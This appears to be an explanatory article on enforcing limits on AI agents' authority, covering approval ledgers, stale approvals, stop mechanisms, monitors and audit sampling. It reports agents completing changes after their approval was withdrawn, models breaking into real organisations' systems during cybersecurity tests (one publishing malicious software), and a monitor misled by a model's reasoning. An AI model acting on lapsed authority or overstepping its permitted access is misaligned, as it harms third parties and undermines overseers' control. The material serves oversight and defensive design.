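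Telling agents to prefer narrow tools helped only a little once tools began to fail. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents chose over-privileged tools less often when each tool was labelled with its level of access, but it treats labels as an addition to outside enforcement. An agent can't choose a tool it doesn't have, so a refund agent should get a function that refunds one order up to a fixed amount, rather than access to the whole payment system. The agent could still use that function to refund the wrong order.

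Giving an agent a narrow tool does not limit its authority if it can reach the same system another way. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that coding agents typically run commands in a terminal where they can access the developer's own credentials. Such an agent could merge a change while its request for approval is still pending. To prevent this, a developer can give the merge credential only to a separate program that checks for approval first, and block every other way to merge.

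A spending limit works only if the payment service applies it at the moment of each payment. If two agents share a daily refund limit with $100 left, and both check it before either pays, each can refund $80 and together they exceed the limit by $60. Time limits can fail in a similar way. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the software frameworks that run agents, found that an action could still complete after the framework had reported a timeout.

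Having one agent do the work and another approve it won't catch errors that both agents share, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents in a group may also reinforce one another's errors. The approving agent should have evidence that doesn't come from the agent it is checking. If the agent that changes a database supplies the only report of what changed, the approving agent can't detect a change missing from that report.

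### Holding back effects and halting a run

A workflow can delay an effect until a program has compared it with what someone approved. In the main example in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid. The paper's system runs the command inside a database transaction, which the database can still undo as a whole. The command succeeds, but an automatic rule in the database also adds a notification that nobody approved. The system compares all the changes with the approved one, finds the notification, undoes both changes and blocks the steps that depend on them.

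On 206 business tasks, the system allowed every correct change and blocked every incorrect one the researchers tested. However, it must be able to observe or block every route to a lasting change, and a database can't stop a payment that has already been sent. If an agent sends money through an outside service and gets no reply, the system can't tell whether the payment went through, so it stops the workflow because a retry might pay twice.

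Pausing or cancelling a run may not stop every action, because several may be under way at once. In the frameworks that *Stop Means Stop* examined, one action could go ahead while the run was paused for a person to approve another action in the same step. A resumed run could repeat an action from before the pause, and a cancelled run could still make changes.

According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), stopping an agent must prevent new tool and model calls, stop any helper agents, and withdraw every open request for approval. If a request stays open, someone who clicks "Allow" on it can set off an action after the stop. The guide advises developers to test the stop button at every stage of a run and to repeat the most timing-sensitive tests thirty times.

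### An agent-written merge under Guarded Commits

Many systems keep approvals outside the workflow, as a click on a review page or a line in a log. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" doesn't show which version she saw, what evidence she had or which rules applied. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead make the approval a record that a program must check before the action takes effect. Their example is a coding agent's proposed change to source files, tests and deployment settings.

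1. A trusted program opens a transaction for the merge. It fixes the version of the approval policy and a plan in which a human review comes before the merge.
2. The reviewer receives a fixed bundle of evidence, including the proposed change, the test output, the results of automated code analysis and the repository's policies.
3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the change. The system adds the decision to a ledger that allows additions but no alterations. The entry includes the evidence, the policy version, the reviewer's identity and a hash of the change, which is a short fingerprint that a different version wouldn't match.
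4. The agent requests the merge. It can't merge the change itself, because only a program called the adapter holds the credential.
5. The adapter compares the ledger entry with the pending merge, and merges only if four conditions hold.

The conditions are:

- The workflow went through the required review on the path it actually took.
- The reviewer decided under the policy version and the state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
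- The change about to merge has the same hash as the approved one.
- If the workflow reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking for a new review, the policy allowed it to.

If the maintainer approves the fix for the discount bug and the coding agent then makes another small edit, the hash no longer matches. The adapter blocks the merge, and the change needs another review. GitHub can also tie an approval to a particular version of the code but, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, not to the evidence, the policy version or the path.

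The published tests cover parts of this design rather than a working deployment. The plan-checking program correctly classified all 999 artificial plans. The faulty ones lacked the review, had the wrong kind of review or left one branch without review. This tested only the checking algorithm, on faults the researchers chose, so it can't show whether an agent could get around the adapter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions to see how often an automatic rule or an earlier decision on a matching case could have replaced a review.

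| Past decisions | Number | Reviews avoided by reusing decisions | Reviews avoided with rules as well | Avoided reviews in which the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 33,056 | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rule) | about 38% |

For code, most of the saving came from a rule that let documentation changes through. For translations, the additional disagreement could be traced through the ledger to a single rule, which skipped review of short, supposedly low-risk passages. People had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it let through. Some of these differences may be stylistic, but the rule was clearly too broad.

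### Approvals that go stale

A matching hash shows that the change is the one the reviewer approved, but not that the reasons for approving it still hold. In the invoice example, the company might put the supplier on a blocklist an hour after approving the update. The agent's request would be the same, but the approval would no longer be valid.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In 12, the product did something beyond what the user had approved, such as running a command with arguments that the prompt hadn't displayed. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have cancelled it. In one of these, the product would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the flaws were in one product, so they show that the problem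 exists but not how common it is.

Approvals can also expire without any attack or mistake. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves continuously, including a network of sensors and a job scheduler. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when first checked were no longer acceptable eight control steps later, which is two seconds in a system that updates every quarter of a second.

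Their remedy gives each approval a lifetime, roughly the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent rate of change. If a network may lose at most 10% of its data, and its loss is now 6% and has been changing by one percentage point per step, an approval lasts four steps. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. A sudden jump can still push the loss past the limit before the lifetime ends. The approvals in this comparison also came from an exact checker, so the figures exclude a model's own errors.

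### The same rule in the prompt and at the service

Santos-Grueiro also compared stating a rule with enforcing it. Agents carried out 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a record. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how often each model then completed the task without authority.

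| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some requests. When the service checked the rule in the same indivisible step as the change, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, since the service and the scoring used the same rule.

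In 22 of the 36 cases without notice, the agents had no way to discover the change, so even an obedient model would have broken the rule. In the other 14, they could have discovered it with their ordinary tools, but Sol went ahead in eight and Sonnet in nine. The stronger models mostly obeyed once they knew about the change. An instruction can therefore guide an agent that has current information, but only the service can catch an approval that lapses after the agent last checked.

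Enforcing a limit on an agent's authority doesn't have to end its task. In a set of coding tasks, Sol, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to the live system and were not told. In 11 of 12 runs, after the service refused them, they published instead to a test system for which they had separate approval.

A check outside the model limits an agent's authority only if failing the check stops the action. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four settings for such a check. In the first, the check is off. In the second, the system records a failed check but still makes the change. In the third, the agent gets two more attempts, and then its last draft goes through even if it fails. Only the fourth setting prevents a change that fails the check from going through.

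### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

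Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran it from that point. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times but had no way to do so. Both the agent and a person should therefore be able to halt the run.

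Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Mythos 5 was much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed it the same outputs one at a time, without the history of the run.

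The statement "You have no internet access" was false in this case, and it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, because an instruction still applies when the network turns out to be open. Closing the connection prevents access even if a model misreads or disregards the instruction.

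The first limit to fail in these incidents was network isolation, which is outside the model. Everyone involved assumed that the network was closed, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence. It now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and it has added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

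A monitor can adopt the mistaken beliefs of the model it watches. A monitor that Anthropic uses to review completed runs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What a clean audit proves

Audits can catch errors that got past every limit, if someone can reconstruct each decision from the log. The log should be written by a program other than the agent and contain the exact artifact, the evidence available at the time, the policy and model versions, the verdict and the changes that followed in outside systems.

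The simplest audit checks a random sample. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent decisions is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

If an auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300 decisions, this rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day could still be making 100 errors a day. If the auditor finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor spots only half of them, finding none in the sample rules out only rates above about 2%.

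The sample has to cover each kind of decision separately. If 1% of an agent's decisions are merges, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Even if all three are correct, the error rate for merges could still be as high as 63%.

A small random sample will probably miss rare, severe errors. In July, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006. A random sample of 300 would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would have required sampling about 55,000. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation runs after the fact. It couldn't have relied on complaints instead, because the first two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

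A targeted check searches every record for a sign of danger, such as contact with an outside network, a deleted database or an unusually large payment. Anthropic's first search still missed some relevant transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further incidents of similar severity, which is reassuring about this kind of failure but doesn't cover harm that leaves no such sign.

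An audit also applies only to the version of the agent that made the decisions. Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation and measured how often each model did something severely harmful. The rate was 22% for Opus 4.7, 39% for Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Anthropic is cautious about small differences between models. Even so, a company that had audited Opus 4.8 and then switched to Mythos 5 couldn't have relied on its earlier results.

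General tests before release may not reveal such a change. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and staff found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now believes this was a mistake. After a model update, an organisation should therefore draw a new sample and repeat its targeted checks. *agent-risk* (2026), which presents a method for assessing changes to agents, retests an approval gate with a stronger agent on 1,400 pairs of runs.

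### Delay, blocked work and full queues

Automatic checks themselves add little delay. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, rechecking an approval and applying the change took about 50 milliseconds in total. Waiting for a person to approve again can take hours, so the total delay depends mainly on how often a check sends work back for approval.

Strict checks send back some good work. In one test, 16 processes tried to update the same record at once, and only one succeeded. Its change gave the record a new version number, which invalidated the other 15 approvals. Some of those updates may have needed another review, but in a separate test the service refused writes because someone had changed a field the agent hadn't read. Tying each approval only to the facts that matter for it avoids many of these refusals, but someone then has to decide which facts matter, and leaving one out can let a stale approval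 through.

Human reviewers can become the new bottleneck. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks for its models faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on each task that the automatic monitors flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use longer. Anthropic eventually froze changes to these tasks for about a month and marked more than 10% of them for repair.

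Audits take up the same people's time. At five minutes per decision, a sample of 300 takes 25 hours. A company that audits four kinds of decision after every monthly model update would need 100 hours a month, not counting time spent investigating errors. Reusing past approvals would save little of this time in software work, since more than 90% of the code changes in Bindschaedler and colleagues' records still needed a person even with an automatic rule. If the queue keeps growing, the company can limit how much work its agents submit or withdraw permissions that need frequent review.
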